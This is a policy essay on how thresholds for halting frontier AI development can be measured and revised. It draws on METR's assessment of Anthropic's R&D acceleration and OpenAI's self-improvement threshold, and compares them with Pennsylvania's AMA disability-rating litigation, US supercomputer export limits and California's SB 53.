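Suppose a company's index score rose by 14 points a year before the break. Its newest public model came out six months after the break and scores 12 points above the level at the break. That is a pace of 24 points a year, or 1.7 times the baseline. An internal model from twelve months after the break scores 27 points above that level. If that model alone set the new slope, the pace would be 1.9 times the baseline. The result also depends on how models are dated. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR dated unreleased models by the day most employees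 could use them. If the internal model in the example were dated by a public launch two months later, its 27 points would have taken fourteen months, and the pace would fall to about 1.65 times the baseline.

A company that reports only on released models can therefore stay below the threshold for longer, and it decides when to release them. Mowshowitz notes that from the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress had otherwise continued at its previous pace. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

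The index affects the estimated ratio most. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so stretching the top of the scale makes recent gains look bigger and leaves older ones unchanged. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the company will have to add new ones, and each addition can change the ratio again.

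METR suggests that its figure for all developers' models is lower, at 1.4, because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz writes in his review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that part of Anthropic's acceleration may also be an artefact of catching up and shifting its focus. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's public index and has now caught up, and a developer that is catching up improves faster than the leader even if the field as a whole does not speed up.

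### Reaching the threshold in November 2026

METR's figures come from a small team that had unusual access to Anthropic and worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team put in the combined hours of two or three full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal benchmark scores, computing data and forecasts. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

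Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the central conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment.

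Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than her colleagues' report. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that from her reading of the report and the RSP, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed." A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

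That review revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public report of August, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it "plausible" that the overall acceleration exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but if a rule had required a halt at 2, the public report would have implied that work could continue, while the private version would have implied that it might soon have to stop.

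Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, answered METR's report on the day it appeared. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

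Anthropic answered sooner, on 10 November, when it amended the filing it had made with the US securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the new text, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic says it had determined that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

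The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in its system card that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future pace. A halt rule, however, would have to specify whether it stops a model or a company.

Earlier drafts of the filing show that Anthropic's assessment changed within about two weeks. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November it had met the threshold. If METR's suspicion about the models of 15 July was right, Anthropic had by then been past the threshold for almost four months, and it had finished training at least two more internal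 models in that time.

The automated R&D threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, at this threshold, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. These goals include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Anthropic also writes the roadmap. In April, after meeting its goal of launching several ambitious research projects, it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for running them.

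### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each kind of risk. In the framework's second version, a model reaches Critical for AI self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress so that a full model generation's worth of improvement takes one-fifth the usual time, for several months.

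OpenAI's threshold is far more permissive than Anthropic's factor of 2. At five times the normal pace, six months bring two and a half years of progress before the threshold is certain to have been met. If "several" means three months, the figure is a year and a quarter, and if it means nine, almost four years. OpenAI does not define "several" or explain how to tell whether one release is a full generation better than its predecessor. Anthropic's figure of about 1.9, or even the 3 that METR would not rule out, would be far below Critical under OpenAI's definition. The two-month halt proposal aimed to replace this threshold with a number that somebody outside OpenAI could measure.

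Another clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it makes that assessment itself. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The clause changes the safeguards OpenAI must apply once a system crosses the threshold, but not the test or the threshold, so a critic who watches only the scores could easily miss the change.

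Anthropic gave a similar reason for its rewrite in February. The worry is reasonable, since a halt by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes the lead, but a halt rule with this exception would be weakest in a close race.

In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to outside users. A sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach the "High" threshold. Mowshowitz lists the five tests in the system card, which are split into two stages. In the first stage, models try to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed and to write faster programs for an OpenAI chip. In the second, they try to train a small language model in less time, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and build machine-learning systems for past competitions.

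Mowshowitz reports a huge jump on the task of training a small model. But OpenAI's version of the Epoch index shows a very small gap between Astra and Sol, although they are on opposite sides of the High threshold. A rule based on that index could hardly have distinguished between them. Mowshowitz thinks the five tests give an incomplete picture and are good enough only when combined with experience from internal use. Outsiders don't have access to that experience, so they have to trust OpenAI for part of the rating.

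He praises OpenAI for admitting the result "rather than dodging". He also noticed that on launch day OpenAI softened the card's wording about self-improvement, in his paraphrase from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". He did not think the edit mattered much, and it did not change the rating. But if the wording decided whether the release went ahead, a company that can revise its assessment on the day of release would need a stricter procedure.

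### Why companies want to revise their own tests

Anthropic argues that a policy needs flexibility because it has to deal with risks that do not yet exist when it is written. It writes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it drafted its first RSP in September 2023. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, and each ability has brought new risks. Developers see these abilities first, and they work in a young science in which a year-old test is often useless.

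The five-task test supports them. METR's corrected estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon is about 12 hours, longer than the two to eight hours that the test covered. If a law had fixed that test as the trigger for a halt, the halt would probably have come well before anyone measured a doubling in the pace of progress. Supporters of an early halt might have welcomed that, but it would have had little to do with the danger that the present threshold describes.

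The autumn's events also confirm that developers see the evidence first. Only Anthropic knew of the models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Yet the company admits that it recognized an acceleration only afterwards, and in August its public wording was more reassuring than its private wording. METR, with a small team and eleven weeks of access, made its own estimate and noticed the difference in wording. Developers' early access is a good reason to involve them in measurement, but METR's study suggests that an outsider with the same data could decide whether a threshold has been met. METR depended on Anthropic for that data, and it notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

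Anthropic did use its discretion against its own interest in one respect. It declared the threshold met based on a forecast, although the main published estimate was still slightly below 2 and it could have waited. But the declaration did not stop any training run. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on the same day the company set a price range for a share sale worth up to $64.4 billion to it and its selling shareholders. The declaration is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if meeting the threshold had required it to stop.

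Outsiders can see some of these powers better than others. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, so anyone can find the April clarification and argue about it. It publishes no comparable log for AECI, so its authority over that measure is hidden. If it adds a benchmark, changes the baseline or leaves out an internal model, the measured acceleration can fall from 2.0 to 1.8 while the figure in the policy stays at 2. Even if a halt rule required Anthropic to publish the old and new figures together, outsiders would need access to its internal benchmarks and unreleased models to check them.

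## Pennsylvania's disability ratings: a named edition or the latest edition

In a case about injured workers in Pennsylvania, courts have already had to decide whether a private body may move a legal threshold by revising the test behind it. A 1996 amendment to the state's workers' compensation law tied how long workers could receive benefits to a percentage disability rating. Doctors calculated the rating from a book that the American Medical Association (AMA) could revise at any time.

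Doctors use the AMA's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment* to express an injury as an impairment rating, a percentage of the whole body. In Pennsylvania, an insurer could demand a rating once a worker had received total disability benefits for 104 weeks. A worker rated below 50% under "the most recent edition" moved from total to partial disability, which paid the same weekly amount but ended after 500 weeks, about nine and a half years. If the insurer asked for the rating within 60 days of the 104-week mark, the change took effect without a judge's ruling, much as an automatic halt trigger would.

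The rating corresponds to the score in the halt formula, the edition to the version, and 50% to the threshold. The Fourth Edition was current when the legislature passed the law. The AMA published a fifth edition in 2001 and a sixth in 2008, but the threshold stayed at 50%.

### How much a new edition changes the ratings

Researchers have measured the difference between editions in several ways. *Comparative Analysis of AMA Guides Ratings* (Brigham, Uejo and colleagues, 2010), which the AMA commissioned, compared ratings of the same 200 cases under three editions. In 2026 Luintel and Hinojosa, of the Texas workers' compensation regulator, compared 363 ratings from 2022 with new ones that five doctors made under the 2024 text of the Sixth Edition. *Comparative Analysis of Impairment Ratings from the 5th and 6th Editions* (Busse, De Vaal and colleagues, 2019) covered 249 Dutch workers, comparing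 those assessed before a change of edition with a different group assessed after it.

| Comparison | Fourth Edition | Fifth Edition | Sixth Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham and colleagues (average) | 5.5% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Luintel and Hinojosa (average) | 5.4% | not tested | 3.8% |
| Busse and colleagues (median) | not tested | 7% | 4% |

The Sixth Edition gave the lowest ratings each time, although Brigham and colleagues did not find its difference from the Fourth statistically significant. Part of the drop comes from the Sixth Edition's rule that surgery usually adds nothing to a rating, because treatment is supposed to improve a patient's condition. Ratings for spinal problems that had led to surgery averaged 13.3% under the Fourth Edition, 20.1% under the Fifth and 9.5% under the Sixth. Brigham and colleagues saw no clear scientific rationale for the general rise in ratings from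 the Fourth to the Fifth.

Texas also has a threshold: a worker needs a rating of at least 15% to qualify for supplemental benefits. In Luintel and Hinojosa's sample, 22 workers reached 15% under the Fourth Edition. Only 12 of them did so under the Sixth, and no one else in the sample did. The reviewers worked from old medical reports, which may have made the new ratings too low. Even so, a change of edition could make a large share of these workers ineligible even if the 15% threshold stayed the same.

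### Why the court struck the provision down

Mary Ann Protz injured her knee in 2007 while working for the Derry Area School District. In 2011 a doctor rated her at 10% under the Sixth Edition, and the district applied to move her to partial disability. Protz argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally given the AMA its power to make law. The Commonwealth Court, which hears these appeals, had rejected an earlier worker's challenge partly because he did not claim that a change of edition had affected his rating. Protz won without showing that a change of edition had affected hers, which would probably have been below 50% under any edition.

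Pennsylvania's legislature may let others carry out a law, but it must make the basic policy choices itself and set standards that restrain whoever carries it out. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board (Derry Area School District)*, Wecht (2017) wrote for the majority of the state's supreme court that the legislature had set no such standards for the AMA. The AMA could write a formula that put nearly every worker above 50%, or almost none. It could publish a new edition every ten years or every ten weeks. It did not have to hold hearings, accept public comments or give reasons that a court could review. Wecht wrote that the AMA had "de facto, unfettered control over a formula" that determined whether benefits would run out.

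Wecht was describing hidden authority. He added that he had no reason to suspect the AMA of abusing its position, but that the constitution limits what the legislature may hand over regardless of how the recipient behaves. He also doubted that a legislature could supply the missing standards. The First Amendment might prevent a state from dictating what a private association publishes, and the AMA was unlikely to take orders from one state when more than 40 used its book.

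The school district replied that an independent doctor carried out every evaluation. Wecht answered that the doctor had to follow the Guides and so could not restrain the AMA. The district also argued that the legislature had made a policy choice to use the latest medical knowledge. Wecht found this circular, since it would make any delegation valid simply because the legislature had decided to delegate.

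Baer (2017), the only dissenter, accepted the district's view. He quoted New Mexico's supreme court, which upheld the same wording in 1996, reasoning that legislators cannot realistically write medical standards and that barring them from using experts' standards would make ratings less accurate. He also worried about other Pennsylvania statutes that refer to the current version of an outside standard. His argument for relying on experts' standards is even stronger for AI tests, which go out of date much faster. But it does not answer Wecht's point about the formula, because a new edition can be more accurate and still change who reaches 50%.

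Chief Justice Saylor (2017) agreed with the majority's core reasoning. He objected to adopting future editions "at least in the absence of" some continuing legislative or administrative review. On that view, a law might be allowed to refer to the latest edition if a public body had to examine each one.

### A faulty reference took the whole threshold with it

The Commonwealth Court had tried to save the law by sending Protz's case back for a rating under the Fourth Edition, the one legislators could have read in 1996 (Pellegrini, 2015). North Dakota's supreme court had also dealt with almost identical wording by interpretation, according to *Pennsylvania High Court Magnifies Protz* (2017).

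Wecht would not read "most recent edition" as "Fourth Edition". The legislature had explicitly named the Fourth Edition in the same act's rules on hearing loss, so it knew how to specify an edition. He also refused to delete only the references to the Guides, because "50% impairment" means nothing without a method of measuring it. The court therefore struck down the entire section. LexisNexis' *Pennsylvania* (2017) reports a ruling two months later that no other provision allowed anyone to change a worker's benefits on the basis of an impairment rating. For sixteen months the state had no impairment threshold. Business Insurance's *Pa governor signs impairment ratings bill* (2018) cites experts who say this raised insurers' loss cost rates by 6.06%.

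### The 2018 repair

The governor signed the replacement, Act 111, on 24 October 2018. It requires doctors to use the Guides' "6th edition (second printing April 2009)" and sets the threshold at 35%. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2017 HB1840 Amended* (2017) replaces "fifty" with "THIRTY-FIVE". A 2026 court opinion reverses the two figures when it describes this change, but the statute it quotes gives the figure as 35%. The House passed the bill 115 to 80 and the Senate 34 to 15, according to LegiScan's *PA HB1840*, so anyone who disliked the new test or threshold could see which legislators had voted for it.

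The Texas study appeared eight years too late to help the legislature, but it allows a rough check of Act 111's 35% threshold. The average rating in Texas fell by 30% between the Fourth and Sixth Editions, and a 30% cut would turn a rating of 50% into 35%. If severe injuries followed the same pattern, Act 111 roughly restored the 1996 threshold. The averages of Brigham and colleagues imply about 44% instead, which would mean the act made total disability easier to keep than it had been in 1996. Neither sample can settle the question, because few of the injuries were rated near 50%. The Texas sample had only ten cases above 20%. Linking AI tests is difficult for the same reason when every anchor lies below the threshold.

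Naming the printing turned out to matter because the AMA now changes its methods between editions. It revised the Sixth Edition's chapters on mental health in 2021, the nervous system in 2023, and the limbs and spine in 2024. A law that said only "Sixth Edition" would have left unclear which text applied. In July 2021, the Pennsylvania Medical Society's *AMA Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment 6th edition* (2021) reminded doctors that they still had to use the April 2009 printing.

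The courts have upheld the new law against repeated challenges from workers. In 2019 the Commonwealth Court rejected a suit by the Pennsylvania AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, reasoning that a legislature that adopts an existing standard makes the choice itself. The state's supreme court affirmed that decision in 2020. Other workers objected that the law changed the rules for injuries they had suffered before 2018. The courts allow the law to apply to those injuries as long as the rating comes after the law took effect.

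Sherri Connelly, who hurt her wrist in 1994 and received a rating of 5% in 2023, argued that a fixed edition would become obsolete. On 31 August, McCullough (2026) refused to reopen the matter in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service (Workers' Compensation Appeal Board)*, noting that the court had already declined to do so in dozens of unreported decisions. Workers had thus successfully challenged the first law because its test could change, but their objection to the second law's fixed test failed.

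### The federal rule and the price of a fixed edition

US federal agencies often give a private standard legal force by citing it in a regulation, a practice lawyers call incorporation by reference. Section 51.1 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits incorporation to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved. If the publisher revises the standard, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation.

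Agencies can take decades to update the edition a rule names. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed an update to its forklift rule in 2022, the rule still relied on a design standard from 1969. In Texas, the commissioner for workers' compensation has had the power since 2005 to adopt editions of the Guides later than the Fourth, according to the Texas Department of Insurance. In 2026 doctors there were still using the Fourth, which dates from 1993 and has no entry for ankle replacement surgery.

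An outdated edition usually favours somebody. Luintel and Hinojosa estimate that the Sixth Edition would have cut payments to workers with 2022 ratings by $42.8 million, or 31% of their impairment benefits. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to prefer the newer edition, and injured workers the older one, whatever they think of the medical merits. Similarly, developers subject to a halt trigger would be tempted to call a test outdated when its replacement would lower their scores.

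A fixed edition does not always become inaccurate quickly. *Comparative Analysis of Lower Limb Impairment Ratings in the AMA Guides* found nearly identical ratings for 23 standard leg injuries under the 2008 and 2024 texts of the Sixth Edition. For those injuries, at least, Pennsylvania has lost little by keeping its old printing.

### Writing a dated reference for an AI test

A halt trigger that refers to "METR's latest task suite" would repeat the wording that failed in Pennsylvania. Naming TH1.1 would be better, but METR's statistical correction of March 2026 showed that this would still be incomplete. The drafters would also have to specify the method and its date, as Act 111 specifies a printing.

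An undated reference also leaves no time to prepare for a new edition. When the Sixth Edition came out in January 2008, Pennsylvania's officials let doctors use either the old edition or the new one until the end of August so that they could take a training course. The Commonwealth Court later held that this grace period broke the law, which required the most recent edition. If a halt trigger had the same wording, a new version of a test would apply on the day its maintainers released it, and a regulator could not give laboratories time to install the new harness.

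The ruling in *Protz* has limited legal reach. It interprets one state's constitution, and New Mexico's court reached the opposite result on the same words. Wecht and McIntyre (2023) attribute the unusual number of such cases in Pennsylvania to coincidence rather than a stricter doctrine, so other American courts could follow the reasoning. The ruling would not bind the parties to a treaty, and EU law has its own limits on what legislators may delegate. It also does not apply to a company's safety policy, which is not legislation. Wecht's objections are still useful to anyone drafting such a policy or treaty, because they identify what was missing: criteria for revising the test, a chance for outsiders to comment, and published reasons that someone else can review.

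Speed is the main difference between the two fields. The AMA took about fifteen years to get from the Fourth Edition to the Sixth, whereas METR announced two revisions in the first three months of 2026. Sixteen months passed between the *Protz* decision and Act 111. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows more than twentyfold in sixteen months. A legislature that took that long to replace a named version could spend most of the period relying on a test that can no longer measure the newest models.

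If a court struck down an AI trigger because of an undated reference, there might be no trigger during those months. Drafters can guard against this with a fallback clause that applies a named version if the power to adopt later ones fails. Pellegrini's court tried to give Pennsylvania such a fallback in 2015, but the supreme court could not find one in the text of the law.

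## Supercomputer export limits and California's annual review: revision on a timetable

If a law names one edition of a test, years may pass before the legislature names another. Drafters can shorten that wait with a timetable that either sets a date for the next review or sets a fixed delay before each change takes effect. The United States used both for its limits on exports of powerful computers, and California will use scheduled reviews for its law on frontier AI models. Neither regime halts development, but the export limits attached legal duties to a capability number, which the government revised repeatedly.

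### A limit that rose almost a thousandfold

US officials rated computers in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which they calculated from a machine's design, mainly the clock rate of its processors. The rating therefore required no test tasks that could leak and no test harness. A manufacturer needed a licence to export a machine rated above the limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and most of the dispute concerned Tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

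*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limit from 1992. The figures below from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in Tier 3. Military buyers faced lower limits until August 2000.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Time since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | about 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | about 2 years |
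| July 1999 | 12,300 | 41 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 7 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 months |

If the 1996 limit had stayed fixed, it would have covered many ordinary office computers by 2004, when most new desktops were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. The White House (1999) made a similar argument for raising the limit in July 1999, saying that business computers had become commodities and that manufacturers would sell five million of them the next year.

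President Clinton also told his advisers to recommend updates every six months. Until then the government had reviewed the limits every two years, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Over the next eighteen months, four increases raised the limit from 7,000 to 85,000, partly to catch up after three and a half years without a change. The schedule then lapsed, and after a change in January 2002 the limit did not change again until 2006. The schedule was set by presidential instruction, and nothing obliged Clinton's successor to keep to it.

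Officials could also predict the result of a review before it began. The Arms Control Association reports that in July 1999, when the limit for the less sensitive Tier 2 countries rose to 20,000, the White House chief of staff said the review six months later would probably raise it to between 32,000 and 36,000. In February 2000 the limit rose to 30,000 or 33,000 (McLoughlin and Fergusson give both figures).

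### Congress adds a waiting period

The defence authorization act for 1998, which became law in November 1997, added a second, lower threshold. Section 1211, as printed in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Five agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence.

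The President could raise this notice level only after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level took effect 180 days after the report. Industry's allies in Congress found this too slow. The House bill *HR 3680* proposed cutting the wait to 30 days, and in October 2000 Congress settled on 60.

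The wait applied only to the notice level. In August 2000 Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. In autumn 2000 a manufacturer could therefore sell a 25,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese buyer without a licence if it gave notice and no agency objected. The wait gave Congress time to pass a law blocking the new notice level, which otherwise took effect without a vote.

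Under the act, the President could add a country to the controlled list immediately but could remove one only 120 days after a report to Congress. A halt rule could likewise require a long wait before raising its threshold but allow lowering it immediately.

### Who proposed the new numbers

Pressure for higher limits came largely from computer companies and their supporters in Congress. Before the July 1999 rise, 79 members wrote to Clinton asking for looser rules, and a Commerce official told reporters, "We're basically doing what 79 members of Congress asked us to do." CCIA (2000), an industry trade group, said it had urged a later rise and welcomed it as "a temporary reprieve". In Computerworld's *ITI Pushes Further Export Control Relaxation*, Dan Hoydysh of the manufacturer Unisys complained that even changes every six months barely kept pace with new products.

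The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explained in *Export Controls* (2000) how officials chose the limit of 28,000 MTOPS. They relied on industry forecasts that computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001, and they set the limit slightly above that.

They used the same method for the rise to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that a coalition of computer companies asked for a higher limit in August 2001. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors, rated close to 190,000, would flood the market early the next year. GAO contacted the ten companies that the President's report had named as producers, and in May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server. A Unisys lobbyist was co-chairman of the coalition that had asked for the higher limit. The Commerce Department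 replied that other governments had also pressed for change, and nothing GAO found shows that Unisys designed the limit for itself.

US manufacturers also gained an advantage over foreign rivals. Most industrial countries coordinated their limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 states, and the other members kept theirs at 28,000 MTOPS when the United States raised its limit to 190,000. The old limit had blocked few sales, though. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15. The higher limit mainly spared exporters the paperwork and conditions that came with a licence.

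The three required findings did little to restrain the executive. In August 2000 the President's report covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. Defense officials told GAO in 2002 that the administration had set the level based on the market and what it believed it could control. GAO called the justifications inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006, but the new limits took effect each time.

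The officials had a serious argument that raising the limit would give up little, because buyers could get the same capability by linking many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO itself reported clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS built from ordinary parts when the limit was 28,000.

That argument does not apply to a halt rule, because a dangerous model is no safer because a rival has built one like it. The method would also defeat the rule, since development would never have to stop if reviewers always set the threshold just above the next expected model. This could happen even with a threshold in the law and reviews held on schedule.

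### A new measure in 2006

By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS no longer measured computer performance well. The formula left out how fast a machine could fetch data from memory and how its parts connected. Specialists meeting in 1997 had already found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

It was less clear who had the power to replace the formula. In 2002 the Secretary of Commerce told GAO that "statutory change is needed to replace or eliminate the MTOPS control metric". In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions of the 1998 act. In February 2006 the President replaced MTOPS anyway, by sending Congress a report. Counsel Stack's text of those provisions shows no amendment after 2000 and still refers to MTOPS. GAO had recommended looking for a better measure, and it did not raise the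 legal question when it reviewed the change.

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, rated computers in weighted teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second, with extra weight for vector computers, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), a working group of government and industry representatives had compared many machines, but its records did not show why it chose 0.75 over the other limits it had considered.

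The numbers 190,000 and 0.75 could not be compared directly to see whether the limit had risen, because they were on different measures. GAO compared the limits using real machines, much as linking uses anchors. Since the 2002 rise, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export to Tier 3 countries. Under the new measure and limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence. The Defense Department objected that computers last three to six years and that many of the 29 were becoming obsolete. That explains why officials wanted a higher limit, but it also confirms that they raised the limit at the same time as they changed the measure.

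### California's yearly advice

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It requires developers of the largest models to publish information about safety but does not stop them from training any model. The law, as summarized in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a "large frontier developer" as a company that trains such models and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

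An analysis for the California Legislature says that the California Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to update these definitions, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year.

Only the legislature can change a definition, by passing a new law, and it is free to ignore the department's advice. The old definition therefore stays in place unless lawmakers act, whereas under the export act a change went ahead unless Congress stopped it. Because a change in California requires a vote, anyone can look up who made it.

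This process leaves little room for hidden authority, but it is slow. If lawmakers acted on the January 2027 advice in late September, the time of year when SB 53 became law, they would be responding nearly nine months later. Meanwhile, what the definition covers can change without an amendment. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, models trained with just under 10²⁶ operations become more capable, so the law in effect covers only increasingly capable models.

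### New problems every quarter

Some programming benchmarks renew their problems on a timetable to avoid contamination. The problems in *ProBench* (2025), for example, all come from contests held between July and December 2024, so a model finished before those contests could not have trained on them. LiveCodeBench Pro has a separate set for each quarter. GPT-5.2 solved 5 of the 15 hard problems (33%) in the set for the third quarter of 2025, a score that applies only to that set.

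With sets this small, luck can trigger a halt. Suppose a rule sets the threshold at 40%, or six problems out of 15, and a model has a one-in-three chance of solving each hard problem. It will solve at least six in 38% of quarters. If evaluators test the unchanged model on four new sets in a year, it has an 85% chance of reaching the threshold at least once.

A rule could require two threshold crossings in a row, or combine a year's problems into one score. Either change makes a false alarm less likely but delays a real one. Combining problems also keeps older ones in the score for up to a year, so models trained in the meantime may have seen them.

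### How much changes between revisions

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate reported for METR's longer tasks, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

| Interval | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 60 days (the export act's later wait) | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 180 days (the export act's first wait) | 3.1 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | about 100 times |

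The rate is uncertain. At the 131-day doubling time that METR calculated in January 2026, a year brings growth of about seven times.

The longer the interval between revisions, the longer the tasks a test needs. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 40 hours at one revision, and the test should still be able to measure the best model at the next. The suite then needs tasks that take people at least 71 hours if revisions are quarterly, and at least 400 hours, or ten working weeks, if they are annual.

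But revising the threshold more often also means converting it more often, and the errors from each conversion accumulate. If the errors are independent and equal in size, twenty quarterly revisions over five years accumulate twice as much error as five annual ones (√20 versus √5).

### Does a fixed date prevent strategic revision?

The main argument for a timetable is that it prevents anyone from timing a revision to avoid a halt. Suppose the threshold is 60, a company's newest model scores 58 in October, and the test's maintainers want to help the company. If they can revise the test at any time, they can make it harder before the next model arrives. A rule that allows revisions only on 1 January would prevent this, so a model that reached 60 in November would trigger the halt.

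But the rule fixes only the date of the revision. On 1 January the maintainers know which models are close to the threshold, and they can choose the new tasks accordingly. In a scheduled review, officials set the export limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a 26,000-MTOPS computer. A waiting period helps, because maintainers who have to publish the new version 180 days before it applies must choose its contents before they know which models it will test. Developers then have those six months to train for it, unless the tasks stay secret.

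Developers can also plan around a known revision date. A company that expects the January version to give lower scores can finish its training run in December and delay the test until the new year, while one that expects higher scores can rush to test before the change. A rule could prevent this by requiring both versions for some months and halting development if a model reaches the threshold on either. False alarms would then become more common, because an error in either version could cause a halt.

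Some errors need to be corrected before the next scheduled revision. Epoch found serious errors in FrontierMath in May 2026 and released a corrected version on 12 June. If a law had allowed revisions only on 1 January, the faulty version would have stayed in force more than six months longer, while horizons grew by a factor of about 3.6. Drafters will therefore want an emergency exception, but this would give whoever decides what counts as an emergency much of the power that the timetable was meant to remove.

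One way to limit that power, based on the export act's rule on countries, is to allow revisions between scheduled dates only if they bring a halt closer. The FrontierMath correction would have qualified because it raised scores, but METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent models' scores, would have had to wait for the next date. A company could then spend months under a halt that everyone knew resulted from a mistake in a formula. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it would be to miss a real danger for as long.

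A timetable also leaves open who drafts the proposals. The law gave the decision on export limits to the President, but the companies supplied the forecasts, and Commerce officials told GAO that they had not independently studied foreign competitors because industry had made its case informally. In 2017 the President delegated the required reports to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also advised on the limits. California's Department of Technology will have similar influence, since lawmakers who receive one recommendation a year will probably start from it. A legislature could depend less on a single adviser by requiring a second recommendation from a body with no stake in the industry, and by requiring both advisers to state how many existing models each proposed change would exempt from the rule.

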